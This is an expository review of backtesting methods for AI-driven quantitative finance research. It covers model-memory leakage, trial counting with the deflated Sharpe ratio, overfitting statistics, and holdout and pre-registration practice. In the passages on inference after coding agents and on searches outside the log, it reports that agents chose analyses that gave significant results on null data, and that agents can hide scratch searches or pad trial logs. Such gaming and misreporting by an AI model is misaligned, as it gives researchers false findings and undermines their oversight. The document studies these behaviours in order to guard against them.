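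Most of this evidence concerns models that choose trades or make forecasts themselves. A research agent that writes a fixed formula can't supply a memorised answer for each day, but its choice of formula can still reflect training data about what worked. If that data shows that large technology companies did well for a decade, the agent may suggest signals that favour them and offer a sensible economic reason. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes agents for institutional investors, warns that a workflow can have properly backtested calculations and still be exposed to future information through the agents that judge and interpret them.

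Hiding the test files does not keep future information out of a backtest if the model's training data covers the test period. Quant-Arena withheld its 2024 prices from the agents, but models released in 2026 were almost certainly trained on text about the 2024 markets.

### Remedies for model memory

The simplest remedy is to test only on dates after the model's training cutoff. The main drawback is a short sample. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new data before it can be clearly distinguished from luck. Claude Haiku 5.5, with a cutoff of June 2026, had less than half a year of such data by November. The test period also has to restart with each new model, after that model's own cutoff.

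Cao and colleagues note that a model's knowledge can effectively end months before the training cutoff its vendor reports. This is harmless if the test starts after the reported date, but it makes comparisons of performance before and after that date less clear. Many studies don't give enough information to check whether the test falls after the cutoff. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026) examined 91 papers on trading with language models and found that only five deducted costs, controlled for leaks and reported the number of trials. It recommends that every paper give the test dates and the model's training cutoff, and state whether the test falls after the cutoff.

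Masking hides a company's identity and the date. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* replaced stock symbols with codes and dates with day numbers, set every starting price to 100, and removed well-known people and products from headlines. In 43 paired runs, showing the real names raised returns by only 1.3 percentage points on average, and mainly made the agents hold more of the market. But Benhenda points out that a model may still recognise a masked company from the context, and *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) notes that removing details may change the meaning of the text.

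Models trained only on text from before the backtest period avoid this problem. DatedGPT is a set of twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, and tests confirmed that each model's knowledge ends at its cutoff. However, each has only 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that run research agents. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduces dated models that can follow instructions, including one trained only on text up to 1999, but reports that they perform worse than current models. Pitinf-Large has more than 500 billion parameters, but it is proprietary, so a buyer should test its claimed cutoff with questions about later events. Dated models may be most useful for comparison. If a strategy works with an ordinary model but not with a dated one of similar size, the ordinary model's memory of the backtest period is a likely reason.

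FinCAD tries to subtract the memory while the model writes its answer. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, run the model on two prompts at once. One contains the financial data. The other leaves the data out and asks the model to recall what happened. For each possible next word, the method combines the two scores:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

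Suppose the model scores "buy" at 2 and "sell" at 1 when it has the data, but 3 and 0 from memory alone. With α = 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the model no longer favors buying. FinCAD sets α separately for each stock and date. α is higher when the model is unusually confident about that date without any data, and lower when the model rates the company the same way at all times.

FinCAD changed results much more in the period the model was likely to have memorized. In backtests of five well-known stocks over 2010–2020, it cut Qwen2.5-14B's final portfolio value by 45% on average. For Nvidia, a starting $100,000 grew to $237,000 with the correction, compared with $1.09 million without it. In 2025, after the model's cutoff, the average change was +1.8%. Across eleven models, FinCAD also brought the ranking for 2010–2020 closer to the ranking for 2025, raising the average correlation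 from 0.78 to 0.85. Masking lowered the correlation to 0.55, and a stronger instruction to ignore later knowledge lowered it to 0.48.

This doesn't show that FinCAD removes only memory. The method may also suppress good reasons to buy Nvidia, and nobody knows what a model without the memory would have done. Li, Wang and Ma call the correction partial, and they tested it only on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. FinCAD also needs the model's word-by-word scores, which many commercial services do not provide.

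Live logging records each prediction before the outcome exists, so the outcome can't leak into it. It is the cleanest remedy for model memory, provided nobody can change the log afterwards and the log includes the exact model version. But it is slow, and a model released next year can't be tested live on the same days. Live results can also mislead. Barton and colleagues retracted three claims from their trading programme, and one p-value (the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect) went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as data accumulated.

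### Checks for programs and checks for people

A program can test for many leaks by changing the data after a given day and checking whether anything the agent saw up to that day also changes. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, the program picks a day, replaces all later prices and headlines with random ones, and replays the run. Everything the agent saw up to that day must be identical in both runs.

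The program's results depended on which days it tested. The researcher planted four kinds of leak in each of twelve recorded runs, for a total of 48 leaks. The agents made decisions only every fifth day, and in the 2026 runs, none of the days the program was preset to test was a decision day. The program missed all twelve one-day leaks in those runs, including one that put the next day's return in the prompt. When it tested decision days instead, it caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms.

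Even a perfect version of this test misses some future information. If a database contains only revised figures, the revisions are already in the past data, which the test leaves unchanged. A list of only surviving companies has the same problem. The test also reuses the model's old answers, so it can't show whether the model relied on memory. Someone has to check where the data came from and what is missing from it.

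| Route | What a program can check | What a person has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Revised or late-dated data | Every record became public before the decision | Whether the supplier kept the original figures, and what its timestamps mean |
| Surviving companies | The list changes over time and includes companies that left the market | Which companies are still missing, and whether they could change the result |
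| Features that use later prices | Past values stay the same when future data changes | Why one feature predicts far better than similar ones |
| Trades before the signal | Each trade comes after the data it uses | Whether anyone could have traded at that price |
| Documents | Each page comes from a snapshot stored before the simulated date | How the archive chose and ranked its pages |
| Model memory | The test starts after the cutoff; the model can't answer questions about the period | Whether the idea itself comes from hindsight |

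A language model can help with the review if it is given a list of errors to look for. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, gave DeepSeek V4 Flash short backtests, some with planted errors. Without a list of possible errors, the model found all six look-ahead errors and all six cases of survivorship bias in code, but only one of six cases where the code had prepared the data using the whole sample. It also wrongly flagged 45 of 48 correct programs. With a list of error types and a warning that many programs were correct, it found every error and raised no false alarms. These were short synthetic examples, and real research code may be harder to check, but a firm can easily give its reviewers, human or model, the same kind of list.

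## Counting trials and correcting for the search

A backtest that uses no future information can still mislead if it is the best of many. A strategy that predicts nothing has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but over four years its measured ratio will vary around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 (one divided by the square root of the number of years). Such a strategy has about a 2% chance of measuring above 1.0. If an agent tests 100 independent strategies of this kind, the chance that at least one measures above 1.0 is about 90%.

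The winning backtest doesn't show how many trials preceded it. The code may be correct and the data clean, and the agent can always supply an economic reason for the result. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury warns that faster iteration on one dataset finds false patterns more efficiently, and recommends correcting for the number of tests, which requires somebody to know how many were run.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

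The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado proposed in 2014, compares the best result with what luck alone would be expected to produce from the same number of trials. Gencay calculates that threshold as:

threshold = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

- N is the number of trials.
- V is the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios, so √V is their standard deviation.
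- γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718.
- Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

The bracketed term approximates how many standard deviations above average the best of N random draws will be. For 100 trials it is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.53. If the trials' Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 × 2.53, or about 1.27.

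| Trials | Threshold | Sharpe ratio needed to pass, over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 2.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 2.45 |

The last column is higher because the best strategy has to beat the threshold by more than its own measurement error. The full formula is:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − threshold) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the strategy's daily Sharpe ratio, and the threshold must also be daily (the annual figure divided by √252). T is the number of daily returns. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis is high when extreme days are frequent, so both adjustments count against a strategy that earns steadily and occasionally crashes. Φ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and the usual pass mark is 0.95. A result of 0.95 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe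 ratio only equalled the threshold would produce a measured ratio at least this high 5% of the time, not that the strategy has a 95% chance of being real.

The threshold rises slowly with the number of trials. Going from 100 trials to 200 raises it from 1.27 to 1.38, so a small miscount in a long search hardly matters. The standard deviation of the trials' results matters more, since doubling it doubles the threshold.

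### What Gencay's searches found

Gencay's main search used daily data on the same 453 US companies, with 2017–2021 for design and 2022–2025 for evaluation. Trading costs were a 0.01% commission, a 0.02% spread, and a price-impact charge that grew with the square root of the trade's size relative to recent volume. Borrowing shares to sell short cost 0.5% a year. The model, gpt-4.1, composed 100 strategies from twenty rotating hints such as momentum, reversal or low volatility. The search never had access to data from the evaluation period. The ledger recorded 102 trials.

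The best strategy bet against recent price moves, using unusual trading volume and a standard indicator of how one-sided those moves had been. Its Sharpe ratio in the design period was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks equally. The threshold after 102 trials was 1.21, which implies that the trials' Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48. Ignoring the small adjustment for skewness and kurtosis, the excess is (1.69 − 1.21) × √5 years, or about 1.07, and Φ(1.07) is 0.86, which is below 0.95. In the four-year evaluation period, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18 and it returned 4.7%, compared with 40.8% for holding the stocks.

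| Search | Trials | Best Sharpe ratio, design | Same strategy, evaluation | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1, US stocks | 102 | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| claude-sonnet-5, US stocks | 80 valid candidates | 0.44 | −0.33 | 0.18 |
| gpt-4.1, US stocks, five repeated runs | 18 each | – | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.15 to 0.29 |

The repeated runs are the hardest to judge. All five produced the same kind of strategy, which trades when prices break out of their recent range, and all five made between 26% and 33% in the evaluation period, but none passed. Rejecting them was reasonable even though they made money on unseen data, because SPY returned 51.5% over the same four years, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.67. The five profitable results also aren't independent evidence, because they come from one model and one stretch of history, and three of the strategies were almost identical.

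Gencay also varied the trading costs for three classic price strategies (momentum, reversal and low volatility). Even with costs halved, the best of them reached a deflated Sharpe ratio of only 0.46.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

A second statistic asks whether picking the winner on one part of the data tends to pick a good strategy for the rest. Gencay calculates it from the design period alone:

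1. Put the daily returns of every trial side by side and cut the period into 16 blocks of time.
2. Choose eight blocks as the first half and leave the other eight as the second. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
3. For each split, find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in the first half.
4. Find where that strategy ranks in the second half, as a fraction ω between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and calculate λ = ln(ω ÷ (1 − ω)). λ is zero at the median and negative below it.
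5. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less.

In a search over nine variants of the classic strategies and benchmarks, the median λ was −1.39. This corresponds to an ω of 0.2, so the variant that performed best in one half of the data typically ranked second from last in the other. The probability of overfitting was 0.83.

The statistic correctly predicted one failure. An agent's search on 39 exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, commodities and currencies gave 0.80, and the Sharpe ratio of its best strategy fell from 0.37 in 2007–2016 to −0.23 in 2017–2025. But the 102-trial search gave a reassuring 0.01, and its best strategy collapsed too. Most of the other candidates in that search lost money, so the best strategy could still rank high while earning almost nothing. A low value is therefore only evidence that the best strategy is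 better than the other candidates.

If an agent sees results for the whole design period before writing its next candidate, both halves of every split have already influenced that candidate. The second half is no longer unseen, so the statistic will probably come out too low.

### What passes, and how much data it takes

A test that rejects everything would be useless, so Gencay checked whether anything could pass. The final requirement was that the 95% confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio in the evaluation period exclude zero. Two passive investments met it on the 39 funds, with nine years of evaluation data. SPY had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 (interval 0.24 to 1.53), and an equal holding of all 39 funds had 0.71 (0.07 to 1.46).

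Time-series momentum, which holds a fund only while its own price trend is up, did not pass. It returned 55% over the nine years with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49, but the interval for that ratio ran from −0.13 to 1.24. Time-series momentum is one of the best-documented patterns in finance, so the rejection may well be a false negative. But a portfolio with random weights returned 23% over the same nine years, so making money is not enough reason to accept a strategy.

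Short samples make false negatives very common. In the example with 100 trials and four years of data, the winner needs a measured Sharpe ratio of about 2.09 to pass. A strategy with a true ratio of 1.0, which many funds would be glad to have, would reach that threshold in fewer than 2% of four-year periods. A failed test on a short sample is therefore weak evidence about whether the strategy works, but it does mean that the backtest alone is not enough reason to fund it.

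More data would help, but waiting for it takes years. Gencay points out that a strategy making thousands of trades a day can build up evidence in months. Spreading a strategy over many unrelated markets should also help. Slow strategies on a few assets are the hardest to confirm, and an agent that searches faster doesn't make them easier to confirm.

### Where the count goes wrong

**Correlated trials.** The threshold formula treats trials as independent, but agents repeat ideas. *AlphaDiverse* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that after one type of hypothesis gave a good result, later rounds often returned to the same economic mechanism. Checks for duplicate formulas don't prevent this, because an agent can write the same idea as many different formulas. In Gencay's main search, the 99 valid candidates used only 22 different sets of features.

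Counting near-copies as separate trials makes N too large and the test too strict, which can fail a strategy that should pass. If the 1.69 strategy had counted as the best of 22 trials with the same spread, the threshold would have been about 0.93 and the deflated Sharpe ratio about 0.96, high enough to pass. The right number of trials is probably between 22 and 102, since strategies with the same features could still use them differently.

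Near-copies can also make the test too lenient, because they reduce V. Suppose ten varied trials have a standard deviation of 0.5, and an agent adds 90 minor variations of an average trial. N rises to 100, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.16 and the threshold drops from 0.79 to 0.40. Anyone who wanted a strategy to pass could pad the log this way. A reviewer can guard against this by grouping trials whose daily returns move together, keeping one from each group, and recalculating the threshold. If the verdict changes, the report should give both figures.

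**Searches outside the log.** Gencay's ledger is complete for a single search because the agent's tools give it only one way to run a backtest. An agent that writes its own code can compare a feature with later returns in a scratch script and submit only the version that worked. A person can also repeat the whole search with another prompt or model. Each of the five repeated runs took 18 trials, so someone who picked the best of the five would have to count 90 trials.

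Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, writes that coding agents make it easy to search over specifications and widen the range of choices that readers never see. dyb, in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, summarises a working paper by Fishman and Sekeres, which concludes that when tests are very easy to run, reviewers should audit the whole ledger of tests instead of the result that survived. For a firm, that means keeping one ledger per dataset, shared by everyone who uses the data, that nobody can edit undetected.

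**Ideas from published research.** Part of the search took place before the agent started, because the papers a model learned from mostly report what worked. If an agent proposes momentum as its first idea, the ledger shows one trial, but human researchers had already chosen momentum from a great many ideas. If it was the best of 1,000 attempts on the same data, with a spread of 0.5, the threshold should be 1.63 instead of zero. Nobody knows the true number of attempts, so the formula can't correct for them. Testing on data from after the idea was published avoids the problem but leaves a shorter sample.

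The threshold formula fails at N = 1 because Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity and one result has no variance. Gencay sets the threshold to the benchmark in this case, normally zero. This is sensible because the expected value of a single draw is the average, but software must handle it as a special case. The formula is also unreliable for very small searches. With two trials, the threshold is about 8% too low, and two results are far too few to estimate V.

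Over four years, a strategy fixed in advance and counted as a single trial passes with a measured Sharpe ratio of about 0.82, while the best of 100 trials needs 2.09. Gencay counted the human trader's system of 84 linked steps as a single trial. It made 34% on gold in 2007–2016, then lost 13% in 2017–2025 while gold returned 257%. A system that elaborate has usually been through many versions, and if its designer adjusted the rules using the same price history, the true count is higher than one. Pre-registration justifies the lower threshold only when the idea did not come from the data used to test it.

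### Whether agents search for significant results

A log shows how many analyses an agent ran, but not how strongly the results influenced its choice. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured this influence with data from an imaginary employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The prompt asked for a "compelling, defensible finding" and let the agent explore. An analysis fixed in advance would give a significant result (a p-value of 0.05 or less) about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

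The error came from which analysis the agents chose to report, not from their code. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's programs on fresh data without an effect, the programs produced significant results in 4–6% of cases, as they should. A reviewer who checked only the final program would have found nothing wrong with it.

The agents' own precautions didn't solve this. Some agents corrected for multiple tests, but which tests they corrected for depended on the data. In an analysis of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when its result was significant. Behaviour also varied by model and task. On minimum wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same specification regardless of the results.

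Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that needs no log. They reset the agent and run it again on many random subsamples of the data. Then they compare how often it picks the original analysis when that analysis looks at least as good as it first did with how often it picks it overall:

corrected p-value = reported p-value × (rate of choosing the analysis when it looks this good ÷ overall rate of choosing it)

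In the employment data, the median ratio was 19, so a reported p-value of 0.01 would become 0.19. With 640 repeat runs per dataset, the correction reduced false positives from 98% to 5.1%. But when the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in only 49.5% of datasets, compared with 78.8% for a test fixed in advance.

This method isn't ready for backtests. It assumes that the data consists of independent units, such as people, and Gunsilius and colleagues exclude time series. It also assumes that nobody changes the prompt after seeing intermediate results, which people supervising an agent often do. But a research team can easily adapt the basic experiment. It can shuffle the returns so that no signal has real value, give the agent its normal instructions, and count how often it recommends a strategy.

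Pressing an agent towards a particular answer has mixed effects. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave agents published studies to reproduce, with and without prompts that nudged them to confirm the published result. With the nudge, the share of tasks Codex failed to finish fell from 17.8% to 0.5%, apparently because it kept working through errors, and its overall accuracy rose from 62% to 74%. But on tasks where the published result could not be reproduced, accuracy fell to 60% for Codex and 70% for Claude Code. An instruction such as "find a strategy with a Sharpe ratio above 1" may likewise lead to fewer abandoned runs but more false successes when there is nothing to find.

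### How far independent agents disagree

An agent that runs only one analysis still chooses it from many reasonable ones. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of SPY trade and quote data and six questions about how the market had changed. The agents' answers varied. Researchers call this variation *nonstandard error* because it comes from analysts' choices and the usual standard error doesn't include it.

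Some agents reached opposite conclusions about whether trading volume had grown. Those that measured it in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both are correct, since the price of SPY rose over the period. The choice of model also affected which measures the agents used. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used the correlation between successive returns, while every Opus agent used a ratio of variances over different horizons.

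Review by other agents left the spread almost unchanged, even though 42% of the agents switched measures. Showing them the five top-rated reports increased agreement among agents using the same type of measure, but largely through imitation. On the volume question, 87% of the agents using dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those using shares switched to dollars.

Agents can also agree too much. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, compared 158 runs of GPT-5.2 with 164 human research teams that had tested six hypotheses on the same European index futures. On most questions, the agents' estimates varied less than the humans'. For the yearly change in clients' share of trading volume, the middle half of the agents' answers spanned 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the human teams. On the more complex questions, though, the agents' typical answer differed from the humans'.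 The agents mostly fitted a straight-line trend and rarely removed outliers or the opening and closing periods, as a fair number of human teams did. Huang, Menkveld and Yu take no position on which group was right.

Ten agents that give the same answer may amount to little more than one analysis, but a person who asks ten agents and keeps the best answer has run ten trials. Gao and Xiao suggest running all the valid versions of an analysis instead of choosing one. One agent lists the reasonable versions, another removes the invalid ones before anyone sees a result, and code runs the rest. They applied this to ten published management studies at a median cost of $56 each. In one study, the conclusion held in 58% of the versions that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative definition.

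A firm could treat a trading signal the same way, by running it with every sensible window, stock list and rebalancing schedule and reporting the median and full range of the Sharpe ratios. Because nobody picks the best version, running more versions doesn't inflate the median, but the firm would still have to count how many signals it tested this way. A person should add any missing versions before the run starts, because agents can miss methods that people often use. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, all 150 agents estimated change with a trend regression, and none used the average relative change that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study.

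## Reserving a final test and fixing the pass conditions

Correcting a backtest for the number of trials requires an accurate count, which is hard to get when an agent does the searching. A holdout, which is data that played no part in the search, avoids much of this problem. If researchers choose one strategy in advance and test only that strategy on the holdout, the result needs no correction for earlier failures.

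A holdout works as a final test only if nobody uses it to choose the strategy. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that FinMem's developers chose the trading agent's risk setting based on its return in the test period. FinMem's reported return therefore partly reflects that choice.

Pre-registration stops anyone from lowering the pass mark later for a strategy they like. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents make pre-registration more necessary, because running one more configuration takes so little effort.

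Zhang uses both safeguards in Autonomous Quant Researcher, the open-source program behind *Hard to Fool*, and reports every campaign run with it, including the failures.

### From the contract to the holdout

A *campaign* is one complete search. Before testing the first proposal, the program stores a contract with the research question, the permitted vocabulary, the code versions, the dates of each stage, the trading costs, the trial budget and the pass conditions. A hash fixes the contents, so changing a cost or a threshold afterwards starts a new campaign.

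| Stage | Reference campaign on SPY | Campaigns on same-day options | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2016–2021 | January 2024 to August 2025 | The agent proposes ideas and the program tests them |
| Validation | 2022–2024 | August 2025 to February 2026 | The program tests a shortlist of at most three |
| Holdout | 2025 onward | February to August 2026 | The program runs the final test once, on a person's instruction |

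During discovery, the agent submits its ideas as data, and trusted code tests them. When the trial budget runs out, only candidates that passed every condition remain eligible. The program ranks them by their weakest result, prefers candidates that differ from one another, and freezes the shortlist.

Some evidence supports letting a fixed rule make this selection. In Report2Alpha-Bench, the four models' candidates looked about equally good in the research years and differed in quality only on unseen data. Zhang and colleagues found that signals selected by a fixed rule scored 48.4 out of 100 on average, compared with 35.9 for the models' own picks. The rule also favoured signals that differed from one another, which may explain part of the gap.

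The stages have to follow one another in time. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) had agents predict 20-day returns on futures contracts and report how well their models did on data they had set aside. When agents set aside a separate stretch of time, the correlation they reported was usually close to what the model later achieved. But 26 of the 28 runs that set aside random days overstated the correlation by more than 0.2, when a typical true value was about 0.11. The 20-day return from one day overlaps with the returns from neighbouring days, and the model had trained on those. A test on such returns needs a gap between stages at least as long as the forecast. Zhang's same-day options need no gap because each trade closes before the next stage begins.

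When a person tells Zhang's program to open the holdout, it first writes a permanent receipt. If it crashes after that, the holdout still counts as used, so nobody can look at the result, blame a crash and try again. QuantHarness also runs its selected strategy once on a separate final period and keeps the result out of the search. But Mao and colleagues use that result only to describe the strategy's financial quality, whereas in Zhang's program a strategy can be rejected because of its holdout result.

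Deciding whether to open the holdout requires judgement. Zhang left one unread after a set of chart patterns all lost money in validation. No holdout result could have justified using them, and reading the holdout would have used up clean data. In another campaign, Zhang opened the holdout for an overnight S&P 500 options strategy under time pressure, with trading costs measured on a single night, and the strategy failed. It makes sense to wait until the costs are known and the holdout period is long enough to be informative.

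A person also sets the costs and thresholds in the contract. If these are careless, freezing them doesn't help.

### The pass conditions

The reference campaign uses these conditions:

| Condition | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Positive edge and positive average profit after normal costs | A rule that only looks good beside a weak comparison |
| Average profit still positive at higher costs | An optimistic cost estimate |
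| Lower bound on average profit above zero | Profit from a few lucky weeks |
| At least 120 trades over 40 weeks in discovery, 60 over 24 in validation and 30 over 12 in the holdout | A verdict based on too little data |
| In validation, no losing year, and at least 15 trades over 8 weeks in each year | Profit from one good year |
| Valid numbers and prices throughout | Gaps in the data |

The lower bound comes from a *bootstrap*, which estimates how much a result depends on chance by resampling the data. The program groups the trades by week, then draws weeks at random with replacement and calculates the average profit. It repeats the draw and calculation 2,000 times and takes the value that 5% of the averages fall below. Drawing whole weeks keeps trades affected by the same news together. If validation tests three candidates, the program uses 1.67% (5% divided by three) instead.

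A candidate has to meet every condition because a combined score would let one strength offset a disqualifying weakness. A rule that made large profits in 2022 and lost money in the next two years could outscore a steady one. Zhang's program calculates a score, but only to rank candidates that have already passed. It also reports how each candidate compares with a control strategy, but this comparison doesn't affect whether the candidate passes. Otherwise, a rule that lost 5% could pass because the control lost 10%.

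*Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing* (Pan, Ding and Giesecke, 2026) applies the same approach to stock signals. Each signal must pass nine checks, whose thresholds the researchers set before any run and never adjusted. For example, a signal must work in a different decade and differ enough from known signals. When the researchers compared their system with five others, no single measure ranked all six consistently, which is another reason not to rely on one measure.

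### A rule that failed its final test

The clearest example is a rule for options that expire on the day they trade. These options made up nearly 60% of the trading volume in S&P 500 index options in 2025, according to HKUST, a university in Hong Kong.

A *put* option pays off when a price falls below a set level. The rule sells one put and buys a cheaper one at a lower level, which caps the possible loss. For example, when QQQ (a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index) is at $500, a trader might sell a put at $499, buy one at $494 and collect $1 per share. The trader keeps the $1 per share if QQQ closes at $499 or higher, and loses $4 per share if it closes at $494 or lower. The $5 between the two levels is the *width* of the spread.

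In its thirteenth run, the language model proposed selling spreads like this on Mondays and Tuesdays, whenever the payment exceeded 10% of the width. The rule passed every condition in discovery and validation. Zhang reconstructed the rule's lost specification and then opened the holdout once.

| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average net profit per trade, % of width | 5.69 | 4.82 | 0.52 |
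| The same on a $5 spread, per share | 28 cents | 24 cents | 3 cents |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Verdict | Passed | Passed | Rejected |

The rule still made money in the holdout, even with costs doubled or its best day removed, and met eight of the nine conditions. Zhang reports in *everything we published died* that the rule failed the ninth, which required a profit in both halves of the period, because one half lost money. A system that accepted any rule with a validation Sharpe ratio above 3 would have approved this one.

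The holdout lasted only about six months, so the measured ratio has a standard deviation of roughly 1.4. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from −2.5 to 3.0, so the result doesn't show that the rule is worthless. The 3.34 in validation is just as uncertain, since that stage was equally short and had only 43 trades. Selling puts also tends to bring many small gains and an occasional large loss, so six quiet months can make it look much better than it is. Rejecting the rule was still sensible because it made about a tenth of the profit in the newest data that the earlier stages had suggested.

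### What the other campaigns found

Zhang ran about two dozen campaigns on options, funds, individual stocks, cryptocurrencies and prediction markets, and most found nothing that passed. In one, the model used 40 trials on overnight S&P 500 options, and no candidate passed discovery. Another tested 120 rules for managing an open options trade and found support for none. A chart pattern called a regression channel met all nine conditions in discovery, then lost 0.22% per session in validation.

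Fixing the conditions in advance matters most when a strategy narrowly fails. One campaign tested selling same-day put spreads on SPY every day, with the upper strike $2 below the current price and a width of $5. This version met every condition except the lower bound in discovery, which fell short of zero by 0.0135% of the width, less than a tenth of a cent per share. Zhang did not relax the condition. A similar version on QQQ then failed the same condition by a similar amount.

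Zhang also tried to avoid the worst losses by not trading on the day after a move of 1% or more. This made the results worse, because the large losses came on the first day of a shock, usually after a calm day. By the next day, option prices had risen and selling them was most profitable.

Pre-registration also helps with patterns that someone notices after the fact. In an earlier set of 20 option setups, six of the seven that survived used calls, which pay off when prices rise. Zhang had looked at all 20 before noticing this, so it could easily have been chance. Zhang therefore wrote down a test for new markets, which required the median difference to favour calls and calls to do better than puts in at least three quarters of the markets. Calls did better in only three of the seven markets, and the median difference was −1.16% of the width.

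Two results passed. The first was that stocks with a high share of trades away from public exchanges tended to do worse over the next 1, 5 and 20 days. The pattern held in every year from 2021 to 2026, with t-statistics between −3.1 and −5.8 (values beyond about ±2 usually count as significant). A result that strong is unlikely to be due to luck, even across two dozen campaigns. The effect came mostly from the tenth of stocks with the highest share.

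The second result is that on days when the whole market crashed, the stocks that fell most tended to recover afterwards. This result calls for more caution because the campaign set out to test the opposite idea, that sharp moves in individual stocks continue. Zhang presents both results as research findings, not as strategies ready for investment.

### Errors that the conditions missed

Some errors got past the original conditions. One was market drift mistaken for skill. An overnight S&P 500 options strategy met every validation condition with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, but it profited whenever the index rose, and the index rose. Zhang now separates the two with a regression:

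profit on a trade = a + b × index move over the same hours + error

The program subtracts b × index move from each profit and tests the remainder. For this strategy, the index's rise explained 56% of the profit, and the lower bound on the remainder was negative. The split is approximate because the value of an options spread doesn't change linearly with the index.

A related error occurred in the campaign with 232 simple rules, where opposite rules could both pass because prices mostly rose during the discovery period. Zhang's fix is to read every condition together with its opposite and treat the pair as uninformative if both pass. The validation stage also gave some protection, since all three shortlisted rules failed every performance condition. A program could also test the opposite of each rule automatically.

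Zhang had assumed some trading costs rather than measured them. Two candidates failed at doubled costs although nobody knew the real cost, so they may have been rejected without good reason. Campaign results now include the cost at which a strategy stops making money, and a written rule requires measured costs before anyone opens a holdout. For same-day put spreads on SPY, Zhang estimated that the highest cost at which they would still meet every condition was between 0.5% and 1.0% of the spread's width. A trader can check whether real orders cost less.

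The last error was look-ahead bias. Of 138 hypotheses about hourly Bitcoin contracts on the prediction market Kalshi, one passed. It predicted a period's outcome using trading volume from that same period. Zhang now labels such results descriptive and doesn't count them as evidence.

Each fix came after Zhang had seen the data that exposed the error, so it is a fair test only for later campaigns.

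### How far to trust the method

Zhang wrote the program, ran the campaigns and reported the results. The code is public, but the market data is not, and the full campaign records are available only on request. This makes it hard for outsiders to check most of the findings.

Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, provides independent support for holdouts. Agents ran 661 experiments across three separate searches for better ways to combine forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Shin assembled the holdout data only after the searches had ended, so the agents could not have found it in their files.

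| Search | Error compared with a simple average, search period | Error compared with a simple average, holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 14% lower | 5% lower |
| Run 2 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| Run 3 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

Run 3 had looked better than Run 1 in the search, so the search results did not show which method would fail. However, the holdout covered only 36 quarters, and the improvements in Runs 1 and 2 were not statistically significant.

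Strict conditions also reject strategies that work. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 makes money in about 69% of three-month periods, so it has only about a 48% chance of making money in both halves of a six-month holdout, the condition that the QQQ rule failed.

An unusual validation period can do more damage. In experiments by Bencsik and colleagues, agents could check their models on a practice year that happened to contradict the longer history. About 96% of valid models had a negative score in that year, but 98% had a positive score in each of the four later years. Requiring a positive score in the practice year would have rejected nearly all of them. Eight agents reversed their predictions to fit the practice year and staked virtual money on the reversed predictions. They lost 24 of these 25 stakes, while 16 of the other 714 stakes lost.

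Short histories make both problems worse. One of Zhang's campaigns had 46 days of data and another had 60 weekends. The data on traded options begins in 2024, so it contains no long decline like the one in 2022. Much of the field has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues could calculate the length of the longest continuous test for 10 studies, and in 8 of them it was less than a year.

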